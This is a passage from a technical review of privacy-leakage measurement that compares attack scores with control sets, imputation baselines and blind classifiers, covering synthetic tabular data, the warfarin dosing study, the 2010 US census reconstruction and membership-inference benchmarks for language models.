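To check whether R measures leakage, a tester needs data with a known amount of it. Nobody knows how much real generators leak, so Giomi and colleagues built a fake one. They split each dataset into separate training, control and *release* sets. The fake generator output a mixture of training and release records, and they varied the share of training records from 0 to 100%. They made 2,000 guesses for each attack and also varied how many attributes the attacker knew or used in a description.

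With no training records in the mixture, R was close to zero for all three attacks on all three datasets. This is a demanding test because the output then consisted entirely of real records about other people, which reproduced population patterns as well as any synthetic table could. An attacker could use those patterns to guess well, but the control comparison removed that success from R.

R rose with the share of records that had leaked and with the number of attributes. With 10 to 20 attributes, it generally levelled off at about the leaked share. An attacker who knows only two or three attributes will often fail to recognise a copied record, so a low R from such an attack is weak evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

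Linkability was the exception. On Adults, R stayed at or below about 0.20 even when a large share of the output was real training records, and on the US Census data it also did not rise as fast as that share. Giomi and colleagues suggest that Adults has too few columns, most of them with only a few possible values, so many people match each piece of a target's record equally well and the attacker cannot tell which synthetic row is the right one. The attack worked much better on the Texas data, where 12 columns have more than 100 different values each.

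An older test by Stadler and colleagues did worse on the same kind of leak. It measures how much less an attacker learns from the synthetic table than from the original. When the secret was the length of a hospital stay, its score indicated almost complete protection even when the output was made up entirely of training records.

The experiment tests only for leaks in which whole records appear unchanged. A real generator may reveal a person's data more diffusely, for example by slightly shifting many statistics, and a search for the closest row can miss that. R is therefore a lower limit on the risk, and a stronger attack could give a higher value.

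### Excess risk in real generators

On synthetic Adults data from CTGAN, Giomi and colleagues found an average R of 0.055 for singling out, 0.016 for attribute inference and 0.001 for linkability. The averages cover many settings, including some in which the attacker knew very little. The linkability figure is especially weak evidence of safety because the same attack had largely missed deliberate copying on this dataset.

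More recently, Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, used Anonymeter on three datasets to test CTGAN and TVAE, another neural-network generator. They ran each configuration ten times. For multivariate singling out on the Adult census data, they report a mean risk of about 0.18 with CTGAN, but the part specific to the training records was only about 0.04. This implies that the attack succeeded about 14% or 15% of the time on the control set, so most of its success did not depend on whose records were in the training data. The 0.04 is close to the 0.055 that Giomi and colleagues found for the same generator.

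The control comparison also changes which release looks worse. With TVAE, the risk on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients was about 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.18 for Adult. But up to about 0.12 of the credit-data risk was specific to the training records, three times as much as for Adult. Yavo and colleagues conclude that only a fraction of the total risk comes from membership in the training data. This fits the Adult result well, but for the credit data the fraction is up to about three-quarters.

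*SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for attribute inference across many more methods. Each method was given 1,000 Adult records. The attacker knew everything about the target except whether their income was high or low, and trained standard classifiers on the released table to predict it. The score is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, so always guessing the more common answer scores 50. The last column applies Anonymeter's formula to the paper's scores.

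| Method | Score on members | Score on control set | Excess | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (blanks out risky values in real rows) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 | 0.74 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 0.50 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges values between real rows) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 | 0.41 |
| Synthpop (models one column after another) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

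The excess was statistically clear only for the first three methods. Cell suppression and rank swapping leave much of the real rows intact, so a large excess is expected. TabDDPM generates every row from scratch, yet it exposed its training records about as much as rank swapping did.

On the control set, the attacker scored almost the same with TabDDPM as with Synthpop, so the two had captured the link between income and the other attributes about equally well. The attacker scored 13.5 points higher on members than on controls with TabDDPM, but only 1.6 points higher with Synthpop. Nearly all of the difference between the member scores for Synthpop (73.7) and CTGAN (51.2) comes from population patterns, which CTGAN had failed to learn from so few records. Comparing member scores alone would therefore make Synthpop look much more dangerous than CTGAN. The attack on CTGAN did hardly better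 than always giving the same answer, so CTGAN's low excess is not evidence of protection.

TabDDPM's result may also depend on the small training set. When Golob and colleagues increased the Adult data from 1,000 to 10,000 records and had the attacker predict many attributes instead of income alone, the average score on members fell from 48.6 to 38.9. They attribute the drop to weaker memorisation of each record, but report the excess over a control set only for the 1,000-record version.

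## How much could an attacker infer without the model?

A control set shows how much of an attack's success depends on the targets' own records, but not how much the release helps the attacker overall. To measure that, a tester needs a no-model baseline, which predicts the secret from the target's known attributes and general data, such as published statistics or other people's records.

Let v stand for the known attributes and t for the secret. The best guess is the value of t with the highest probability Pr(t | v), which is the most common value among people who share those attributes. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the tester estimates them by training a predictor on other people's complete records. Statisticians call this *imputation*, and survey researchers have used it to fill in missing answers since the 1970s. A simple method copies the answer from a similar record,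 while a neural network can learn more complicated relationships.

A baseline predictor gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could infer without the model. If the predictor is crude or has few records to learn from, an attack can beat it merely because the model captures population patterns that the predictor missed.

### Imputation against published attacks

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made this comparison for classifiers, which assign records to categories instead of generating new ones. They trained one neural network on 50,000 US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year, and another on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

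Suppose an attacker knows everything in a patient's record, including the procedure, except whether the patient is Hispanic. The attacker submits the record to the model with each possible answer and keeps the answer that makes the model more confident in the correct procedure. Earlier attacks by Yeom and colleagues and by Mehnaz and colleagues are variants of this attack. Jayaraman and Evans also tested the model's confidence alone and a combined attack that multiplies the confidence by the probability from imputation. The table shows how often each method was right.

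| Method | Gender (census) | Race (census) | Gender (hospital) | Ethnicity (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, no model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

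For race, two attacks were right only 6% of the time because they ignore how common each value is. The combined attack did best for all four secrets, but it beat imputation by only 1 or 2 points for three of them. Gender in the census data is an exception, since the model's confidence alone beat imputation by 4 points. Overall, Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the earlier attacks reveal no more than an attacker could work out without the model.

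That conclusion holds for attackers who already have many records from the same population. Jayaraman and Evans therefore varied how many records the attacker had, and gave the attacker the more realistic goal of picking out 100 Hispanic patients from 10,000 members. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.28.

They also designed a white-box attack. The attacker takes the records of patients whose ethnicity they know, marks all of them as Hispanic, and runs them through the model. Some neurons still respond more strongly to the records of patients who really are Hispanic, because those neurons react to other attributes correlated with being Hispanic. The attacker picks the ten neurons with the strongest correlation and uses their response to score each target. The table gives the precision of imputation alone and of each attack combined with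 imputation.

| | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Black-box attack | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| White-box attack | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained nothing measurable from the model. With 50 records, imputation did worse than random picks, while the white-box attack was right half the time. The model also helped when the attacker's own data were unrepresentative. With 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals, which have fewer Hispanic patients, imputation scored 0.44 and the white-box attack alone scored 0.49.

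This gain came from what the model revealed about Hispanic patients in Texas hospitals in general, not from the members' own records. In a version of the model trained with differential privacy, the white-box attack alone scored 0.49 on members and 0.48 on non-members. It also kept its lead over imputation when the attacker had only 50 records, at 0.46 against 0.24. In another test, Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients, about 39 on average, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, although the new model had never been trained on their records.

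A no-model baseline therefore means little unless the tester states how much data the predictor had. The same white-box attack looks harmless compared with a predictor that had 5,000 records, but serious compared with one that had 50.

### The warfarin model

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied whether someone could learn a patient's genes by running a dosing formula backwards. The formula predicts a patient's dose from these genes and from details such as age, height, weight and race.

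The attacker knows the patient's dose and background. They try each possible variant of the gene in the formula and see how close the predicted dose comes to the real one, then weight each variant by how common it is and choose the most likely. For VKORC1, the attack guessed correctly in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, where the most common variant accounts for 75% of patients, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing that variant.

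The 22 points are the attack's advantage over a guesser who ignores everything known about the patient. Francis points out that Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked 853 patients whose records they had kept out of the training data. The attack was only 3 points less accurate on them than on the 2,644 patients in the training data, so at least 19 of the 22 points came from the general relationship between gene, dose and background. In Anonymeter's terms, the excess risk is 3 points out of a possible 45, or an R of about 0.07.

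Francis concludes that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the risk and did not recognise the held-out patients as a better baseline. The original paper is more careful than this suggests. Fredrikson and colleagues reported the gap, described it as a leak about the training patients in particular, and found that it persisted on average over 100 other splits of the data. But they presented the 22-point gain as their main evidence of a privacy risk, and most of that gain applied equally to patients outside the training data.

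Comparing with held-out patients is a control comparison, because the attacker uses the dosing formula on both groups. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a regression directly on the patient records to predict VKORC1, which is closer to a no-model baseline. It was about 5 points more accurate than the attack, so an attacker with similar records would not need the dosing formula. However, an attacker might not be able to get such records. This dataset was public, but Fredrikson and colleagues used it to represent the many medical datasets that are not.

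### The 2010 US census

The best-known dispute over a missing baseline concerns published census tables rather than a generative model. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single *blocks*, the smallest census areas. Some blocks have only one resident, whose answers the tables could reveal. To protect people's answers, the Bureau had exchanged some households between areas before compiling the tables, a method called *swapping*.

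The Bureau later tested whether someone could reconstruct individual records from the tables. For each block, a computer searched for a list of residents whose ages, sexes, races and ethnicities would produce the published counts. According to John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, 46.48% of the reconstructed people matched a real resident of the same block on all four traits. Abowd called the findings "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", as Hullman (2021) recounts in *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy*. For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds noise to every population count below the state level.

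Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, then drew random age and sex combinations, such as "female, 34", and looked for them in each block. On average, 52.6% of the combinations matched someone. They then assigned everyone the most common combination of race and ethnicity in their block, which is correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

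This baseline depends partly on the release, since it takes the most common race in a block from the published tables. But the Bureau publishes those tables so that people can learn such facts about an area.

In a later experiment, the Bureau swapped half of all households into other blocks, far more than in any real release, and repeated the reconstruction. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that the drop was so small because most matches never depended on who lived in the block. This explanation is more plausible than the Bureau's conclusion that the result proves even extreme swapping gives no protection.

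Small blocks are different, because few random combinations match anyone there. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau matched just over 20% of people on all four traits, while random guesses matched only 2.6% on age and sex alone. Ruggles, in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, identifies this as Hullman's main objection. Ruggles and Van Riper reply that the tables list residents by sex, race, ethnicity and five-year age group, so anyone could turn the tables into individual rows and guess the exact age correctly one time in five. That explains why the match rate was only 20%, but it does not mean the matches were luck, because the other traits still come from the tables.

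#### The majority rule and the people it misses

The Bureau had also tested how well an attacker who knew people's correct age, sex and address could infer their race and ethnicity. The attack made a guess for 85% of people and was right about 75% of the time. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, reached the same precision for 98% of people using the address alone, by assuming that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block. For 11% of people, this rule was right virtually every time, because many blocks have residents of only one race and ethnicity.

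Francis applied the rule to the 2010 tables with the new noise added, and it worked almost as well as on the original tables. So either the new protection fails, or this kind of inference was never a breach. The Bureau's explanation of its methods supports the second reading. The Bureau writes that someone who knows Bob lives in Montana may guess he is white, because 89.4% of respondents there are, and that the new system permits such inferences on purpose.

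Francis's figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy somewhat, because he checked its guesses against the swapped tables rather than the confidential answers. Swapping tends to remove unusual households from small blocks, which makes these blocks look more uniform than they are. The larger problem is that the rule is wrong about everyone who differs from the majority in their block, and these people, like the women among the construction workers, have the most to lose.

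*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) revised the official analysis to focus on residents whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination in their block. The majority rule always guesses that combination, so it scores zero on these residents by definition. In blocks that the attack had reconstructed perfectly, it inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. These people make up about 1.1% of the population, although Francis gives the share as 0.3%. According to Francis, the analysis compared the attack with random guesses drawn from the mix of minority residents in each block.

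The revised analysis also answers part of an objection in Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so no attacker could know which one was right. Abowd and colleagues report that, with ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker can confirm from published data alone that the reconstruction is perfect in 70% of blocks. But these are mostly small blocks, with 97 million residents in total, and the attacker still lacks that certainty for the other two-thirds of the population.

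Francis has two remaining criticisms. First, the attacker in the official analysis knows people's names but does not use them, although surnames are good predictors of Asian or Hispanic origin and first names can help distinguish black from white residents. A baseline that used names would be harder to beat. Second, Abowd and colleagues describe a more direct test, which would compare the results with and without each target's record, but they did not run it because it would take too much computing.

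Even so, it is hard to attribute the whole 95% to population patterns. If a block has one Asian resident and that person's record is missing from the census, the tables will show no Asian residents there, and an attacker who relies on the tables will have no reason to guess "Asian". Abowd and colleagues also note that they used only 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and no household information, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

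Critics reply that the threat remains hypothetical. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, states that no outsider is known to have used the census to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census collects little sensitive information and that the noise will make the data less useful for research. Abowd and colleagues argue that the alternatives would either leave people exposed or damage the data more.

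The baselines show that chance and the make-up of each block account for most of the 46% in the original claim, but neither explains the exposure of a small minority of residents.

### Leaving out the target

Francis proposes a way to run the comparison the census analysts skipped that takes less work. For each target, the tester trains a predictor on everyone else's records in the original data and uses it to guess the target's secret. The tester then runs the attack on the actual release, which includes the target.

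Anonymeter's control attack takes its guesses from the synthetic table, which may have lost some of the patterns in the real data, and uses the attacker's own method, which may be poor. Francis's predictor learns from the original records and can use any technique. His software uses a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. To save time, it leaves up to 1,000 targets out of the training data at once instead of retraining for each one.

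No real attacker has the original data on everyone except the target. Francis intends the baseline as a theoretical limit, arguing that even someone with all of that data could not violate the target's privacy if the target is independent of everyone else.

That condition matters more here than in a comparison based on synthetic data, because the predictor learns from exact records. When Francis deliberately duplicated records, a random forest with default settings produced a much too high baseline. More cautious settings removed most of the error when each record had one or two copies, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by about 10%, which makes the release look riskier than it is.

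The attack and the baseline use different methods, so a gap between them can also arise because one method predicts better than the other. If the tester chooses a weak predictor as the baseline, a stronger attack may beat it by using population patterns alone. Running the same attack on a control set avoids this problem.

#### Counting only confident guesses

Francis's other change is to let the attacker abstain. Both the attack and the baseline give each guess a confidence score, and the tester computes precision and recall at several thresholds, where recall is the share of targets on which the attacker makes a guess. Each pair of precision P and recall R is then combined into one score:

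PRC = P · (1 − (log R / log R_min)^α)

Francis sets α to 3 and R_min to 1 in 10,000. With these values, recall matters little until it is very low. An attacker who guesses about 1 target in 100 keeps 87.5% of their precision as their score, and one who guesses about 1 in 1,000 keeps 58%. The tester takes the best score for the attack and the best for the baseline, and calculates the *anonymity loss coefficient*:

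ALC = (PRC_attack − PRC_baseline) / (1 − PRC_baseline)

This is Anonymeter's formula for R, with PRC scores in place of success rates.

Suppose a release contains intact copies of 100 out of 1,000 people's records, and the attacker can recognise these copies because they match the known attributes exactly. The attacker is right about 98 of these 100 people and about 450 of the other 900, or 54.8% overall. A predictor trained on the original data is right 55% of the time, so comparing overall accuracy shows no leak.

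Now suppose the attacker and the predictor each submit only their 100 most confident guesses. The attacker is right 98 times and the predictor 70 times. With a recall of 10%, their scores are 0.96 and 0.69, and the ALC is 0.89. The attacker's poor guesses about the other 900 people had hidden this leak.

Francis tested the method on nine datasets, using each column in turn as the secret. To make anonymised versions, he swapped values at random within each column. When he swapped 80% of the values, both his method and an older one similar to Anonymeter rated every attack as safe. When he swapped only 20%, his method rated 25.5% of the 8,883 attacks as risky where the older one rated them as safe. The opposite happened for only 1.5%.

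A stronger baseline makes any given attack look less dangerous, but Francis also lets the attacker choose which targets to guess about, while the older method required a guess about everyone. With 80% of the values left in place, many rows were nearly intact, and an attacker who guessed only when the match was good could be right far more often than average. When Francis kept his stronger baseline but required a guess for every target, the test missed 17.1% of the cases, so recall accounts for much of the difference, though not all of it.

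The 25.5% figure comes from weakly anonymised tables and from attackers whose known attributes identified most people uniquely, so it does not describe synthetic data in general. It also depends on Francis's choice to call an attack risky when the ALC exceeds 0.5. At his threshold for a serious loss, 0.75, the older method missed only 1.2%.

### Is population inference a privacy loss?

Francis's predictor has every record except the target's, so an attacker gains no advantage over it by learning a new population pattern from a release. Against a predictor with only 50 records, the same knowledge counts as an advantage. The choice between these baselines depends partly on whether inference from population patterns is a loss of privacy.

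According to Jayaraman and Evans, the computer scientist Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that a release creates a privacy risk if it helps someone infer personal information about an individual more accurately, whether or not that individual's record was in the data. For example, an insurer who knew a patient's dose and background could use the warfarin formula to guess the patient's VKORC1 variant correctly about 55% of the time, instead of 36%, even if the patient had never taken part in the study.

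Hittmeir, Mayer and Ekelhart (2020), in *A Baseline for Attribute Disclosure Risk in Synthetic Data*, similarly argue that a synthetic table can violate a person's privacy even if none of its rows belong to her. In their example, someone knows a neighbour's age, occupation and marital status and uses a synthetic census table to guess her income. They consider her privacy violated if the table makes a correct guess highly likely. They accept that an attacker learns little from correlations that everyone already knows. They are concerned with patterns that are not public, which are common in business data and in data about small groups.

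The main reply is that withholding one person's record would not prevent the inference. If one of the 2,644 patients had refused to take part in the warfarin study, the formula and the insurer's guess would have been almost the same. Using that patient's record therefore did not harm the patient. For the same reason, Bun and colleagues deny that the link between smoking and cancer violates any smoker's privacy.

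People who define privacy by what happens to a person's own record conclude from this fact that no violation took place, while those concerned with the effect on the person think it makes matters worse, because nobody can escape the inference by opting out. Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position. In their view, releasing the model adds no risk if the population pattern is already public. If the pattern is not public and an attack beats imputation, they see a legitimate cause for alarm, even when members are no more exposed than anyone else.

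The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. People can avoid a record-specific leak by withholding their data, and a developer can limit it with differential privacy. Neither measure reliably stops population inference, as the Texas hospital model showed, so the developer would have to restrict access to the model or limit what it discloses about the population.

Hiding the pattern itself can cause harm. Fredrikson and colleagues found that adding enough noise to the warfarin formula reduced the attack's accuracy to about 5 points above the 36% baseline, because the formula no longer captured the link between gene and dose well. In simulated clinical trials, formulas with that much noise led to worse doses, and the risk of death and other serious harm rose by up to 26% compared with the standard practice of starting every patient on the same dose.

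## How do badly chosen non-members create false evidence of leakage?

An attacker who ignores the model should be right only 50% of the time when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that this holds if both groups come from the same distribution, because the text then contains no clue to membership.

Beating random guessing does not by itself show leakage if members and non-members differ in other ways. Suppose someone adds "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every member and to no non-member. An attacker who looks for the phrase will be right almost every time, even if the model has retained nothing.

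A rarer clue also helps the attacker. If a clue appears in a fraction a of members and b of non-members, flagging every text that contains it gives an AUC of 0.5 + (a − b)/2. A phrase that appears in 30% of members and no non-members therefore gives an AUC of 0.65 and a true-positive rate of 30% with no false positives.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a program that produces the same output whatever its training data, and so cannot leak. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an attacker can still separate them by vocabulary and topic. An auditor who assumes a 50% baseline will conclude that the program leaks.

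### Familiar topics mistaken for memory

The owner of a tabular dataset can split it at random into members and non-members before training a generator. Developers of large language models often disclose little about their training data, and few release a random held-out sample, so testers assemble the two groups afterwards. They take members from sources the developer probably used, and non-members from texts published after the model's training data ends. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) identified at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on groups like these.

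Most of these attacks measure how well the model predicts a text, because training on a text makes it more predictable. Min-K%, for example, averages the model's log-probabilities for the least expected words in a passage and flags the passage as training data if the average is high. But a model also predicts a passage badly when it concerns events that happened after training, so a text's date can affect the result even though these attacks don't look for dates.

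*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that badly chosen non-members alone can make an attack appear successful. The paper tested the Pythia language models, whose training data are public, on WikiMIA, which uses Wikipedia passages from before 2017 as members and passages from after 2023 as non-members. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7. Maini and colleagues then replaced the members with older Wikipedia passages that Pythia's developers had kept out of training. The AUC was still 0.7, even though the set no longer contained any members. When they compared real members with held-out Wikipedia passages from the same dataset, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

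### Eight evaluation sets

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how widespread the problem was. They took eight evaluation sets from earlier papers, seven for language models and one for image generators, and tried to separate members from non-members without consulting any model. They used three methods, all of which read only text:

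- *Date detection* extracts every date in a text and flags the text as a member if all of them fall before a cutoff.
- *Word counts* serve as input to a standard classifier, which learns which words are more common in members. Researchers call this a *bag-of-words* classifier because it ignores word order.
- *Greedy selection* looks for short sequences that occur in many members and few non-members. It picks the sequence with the best ratio of true to false positives, then the next best, and flags any text that contains one of them.

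The last two methods learn from labelled examples, so they could score perfectly by memorising them. Das and colleagues therefore trained them on 80% of each set and tested them on the remaining 20%.

| Evaluation set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Word counts |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Word counts |
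| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Greedy |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Word counts |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Dates |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Greedy |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Greedy |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Greedy |

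The blind classifier scored higher than the best attack on a model on all eight sets, although some margins are too small to mean much. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg set and the two sets that compare months of arXiv, a website for scientific papers, because the originals were not public, so the two scores for those three sets come from similar but not identical data. More importantly, most of the blind scores are far above chance. On WikiMIA, even date detection flagged 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best attack did.

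The BookMIA result is less clear-cut than it appears in the table, because several passages can come from the same book. The word-count classifier may learn a character's name from one passage and recognise it in another. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. This is still far above 0.5, so members and non-members clearly differ, but it is below the best attack's AUC of 0.880.

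### Three causes of the difference

A systematic difference between two sets of data is called a *distribution shift*, and the most obvious cause here is that members and non-members date from different periods. In WikiMIA, six years separate the latest member from the earliest non-member, and the passages describe events, so many contain a year. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared the same kind of older arXiv papers with non-members from progressively later periods, and the attacks improved as the gap widened. Choosing newer non-members cannot make a model remember more of its training data, so the improvement must come from the shift.

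Choosing non-members dated close to the members helps only if both groups cover a short period. One of the arXiv sets uses non-members from March 2023, immediately after the training data ends, but its members include all earlier papers. Das and colleagues flagged every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later as a member, which caught 10.6% of the members with no false positives. When the members came only from February 2023, the two groups were much more alike, but topics had still changed. Together, the terms "GPT-4" (a model released on 14 March) and "iccvfinalcopy" (a formatting label from a conference with a deadline on 8 March) were about 25 times as common in the March papers.

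Shift can also arise when testers copy the collection process imperfectly. For the Gutenberg set, the testers limited both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were books that Project Gutenberg added to its website after February 2019. The site had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Small differences like this let the greedy method flag 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Without the prefaces, it still flagged 16.6%. Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each book in their version, and their word-count classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. Old spellings such as "mediæval" and a racial slur were among the most informative words, which suggests that the later additions were a different selection of books or had been edited differently.

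Removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data can itself make members and non-members differ. Some language models come with a random set of held-out texts, but these often share passages with the training data, so Duan and colleagues removed the ones that overlapped too much. Meeus and colleagues found that a word-count classifier scored about 0.5 on the original random split. After the strictest version of this cleaning, it scored 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on computer code, because the non-members that remained were unusual. Wang and colleagues point out that when two copies of a rare document are both in the training data, removing duplicates there leaves one, but when both are in the held-out set, both remain, because the cleaning compares held-out texts only with the training data.

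The third cause is a small number of outliers that remain recognisable after testers have matched the groups on average. LAION-MI tests image generators trained on LAION, a collection of web images with English captions. Its non-members come from a sister collection with captions in other languages. The images were passed through LAION's quality filter and the captions were translated. A classifier was then trained to tell members from non-members, and the examples that were hard to classify were kept.

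The translation made the non-members' captions distinguishable from the members'. A non-breaking space, a character that the translation program could not produce, appeared in 0.30% of members and no non-members. Two Russian letters were also several times as common in members, because web captions written mainly in English sometimes contain stray foreign characters. The greedy method combined many such clues from the captions alone and flagged 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack on an image generator.

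An average measure such as AUC hides a difference like this. A classifier that flags 8.9% of members and 1% of non-members, and ranks the rest at random, has an AUC of only 0.54. This may be one reason why *FiMMIA* (2025), which measured shift by AUC, found LAION-MI mostly unaffected and most other recent text and image sets badly shifted. Its classifier for LAION-MI also used image features, which would not reveal a translated caption.

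### What a winning blind classifier proves

If a blind classifier matches or beats an attack, the attack's score doesn't show that the model leaks, because differences between members and non-members could explain it. Suppose a blind classifier flags 95 of 100 members by their dates, and an attack on the model flags 43. The model may have retained nothing, and the attack may have flagged those 43 texts because their topics were familiar. Or the model may have memorised all 43 word for word. The scores would be the same either way, so the tester can't tell from them whether the model leaks.

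The comparison therefore does not prove that the attack used nothing from the model. When Das and colleagues describe the attacks as performing "worse than chance", they mean worse than a blind classifier that learned from labelled examples. For example, BookMIA's members come from books that earlier work had shown GPT-3 to have memorised, so an attack on GPT-3 may well have detected real memorisation, although the evaluation cannot show how much.

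A model can still leak training data even when a blind classifier succeeds. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) trained a small Pythia model further on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. An attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from Trump's second term, but only about 0.6 when they were other Biden-era titles. Most of the apparent success came from the change of administration, but the model did reveal something about its training data.

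Evidence of leakage is weaker for the original training of language models, when a model usually sees each text only once or twice. Wang and colleagues tested six published attacks on Pythia models with a cleaner split between members and non-members, and every AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52. But they also cite Hayes and colleagues, who succeeded against language models with an attack that trains many comparison models and so needs far more computation.

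A poor score for a blind classifier also proves little. Meeus and colleagues note that word counts, like other no-model baselines, give only a lower limit on how well the shift can be detected. An attack that beats them may just be better at detecting the shift.

#### False accusations

These errors matter most when someone uses membership inference as evidence in a copyright dispute. Suppose a publisher accuses a developer of training on an article from 2019. The publisher tests the attack on articles that appeared after training, and because it flags only 1% of them, puts the risk of a false accusation at 1%. But newer articles are harder for the model to predict, so the attack is less likely to flag them than an older article that the model has also never seen.

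*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem, which would remain even without a shift. The relevant false-positive rate is the share of models trained without the 2019 article that the attack would wrongly flag as trained on it. Suppose half of all such models predict this article well, but they all predict other unseen articles badly. The true rate is then 50%, while the rate measured on other articles is zero. To measure the right rate directly, the publisher would have to train many large models without the article, which is too expensive and usually impossible without the developer's data.

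### Subtracting a substitute model's score

A tester who can't obtain matching non-members can instead measure the shift and subtract it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, October 2026) takes this approach. A *tabular foundation model* learns from a large collection of tables and can then predict the missing labels in a new, partly labeled table without further training. The audit tests whether a whole table was in the training collection.

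Wahdany and colleagues give the model many altered versions of each table and record 678 measurements of its answers. In one test, they include some of the rows that the model has to label in its input, but with wrong labels. A model that remembers the table may still give the right answers. Other tests shuffle columns, add noise or ask the model to predict a different column. The auditor trains a classifier on the measurements from tables whose membership is known, then uses it to predict whether one more table was a member.

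The developers of one of the models, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, excluded every table with 150 rows or fewer from training, and Wahdany and colleagues used those small tables as the non-members. Every member is therefore larger than every non-member. Wahdany and colleagues removed measurements tied to table size, but size can affect a model's answers in other ways.

To find out how much such differences contributed, Wahdany and colleagues repeated the procedure with a substitute model, TabPFN-2.5, which had learned only from artificial tables generated during training. It had never seen any of the members, so any success the classifier had with it had to come from differences between the tables. The researchers count as leakage only the amount by which the target model's AUC exceeds the substitute's. Unlike Anonymeter's control comparison, which uses different records with the same release, this one uses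 the same records with a different model.

| Target model | AUC, target | AUC, substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 ± 0.005 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 ± 0.034 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 ± 0.006 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 ± 0.043 |

These figures come from the strongest of three classifiers overall. The TabDPT result depends on that choice, since its excess was −0.011 with the simplest classifier. For nanoTabPFN, members and non-members came from the same table generator, so 0.5 is the right baseline, and the substitute's score of 0.497 confirms it. Wahdany and colleagues see little or no leakage in this model, but an AUC of 0.539 with a margin of 0.004 looks like a real but very small signal.

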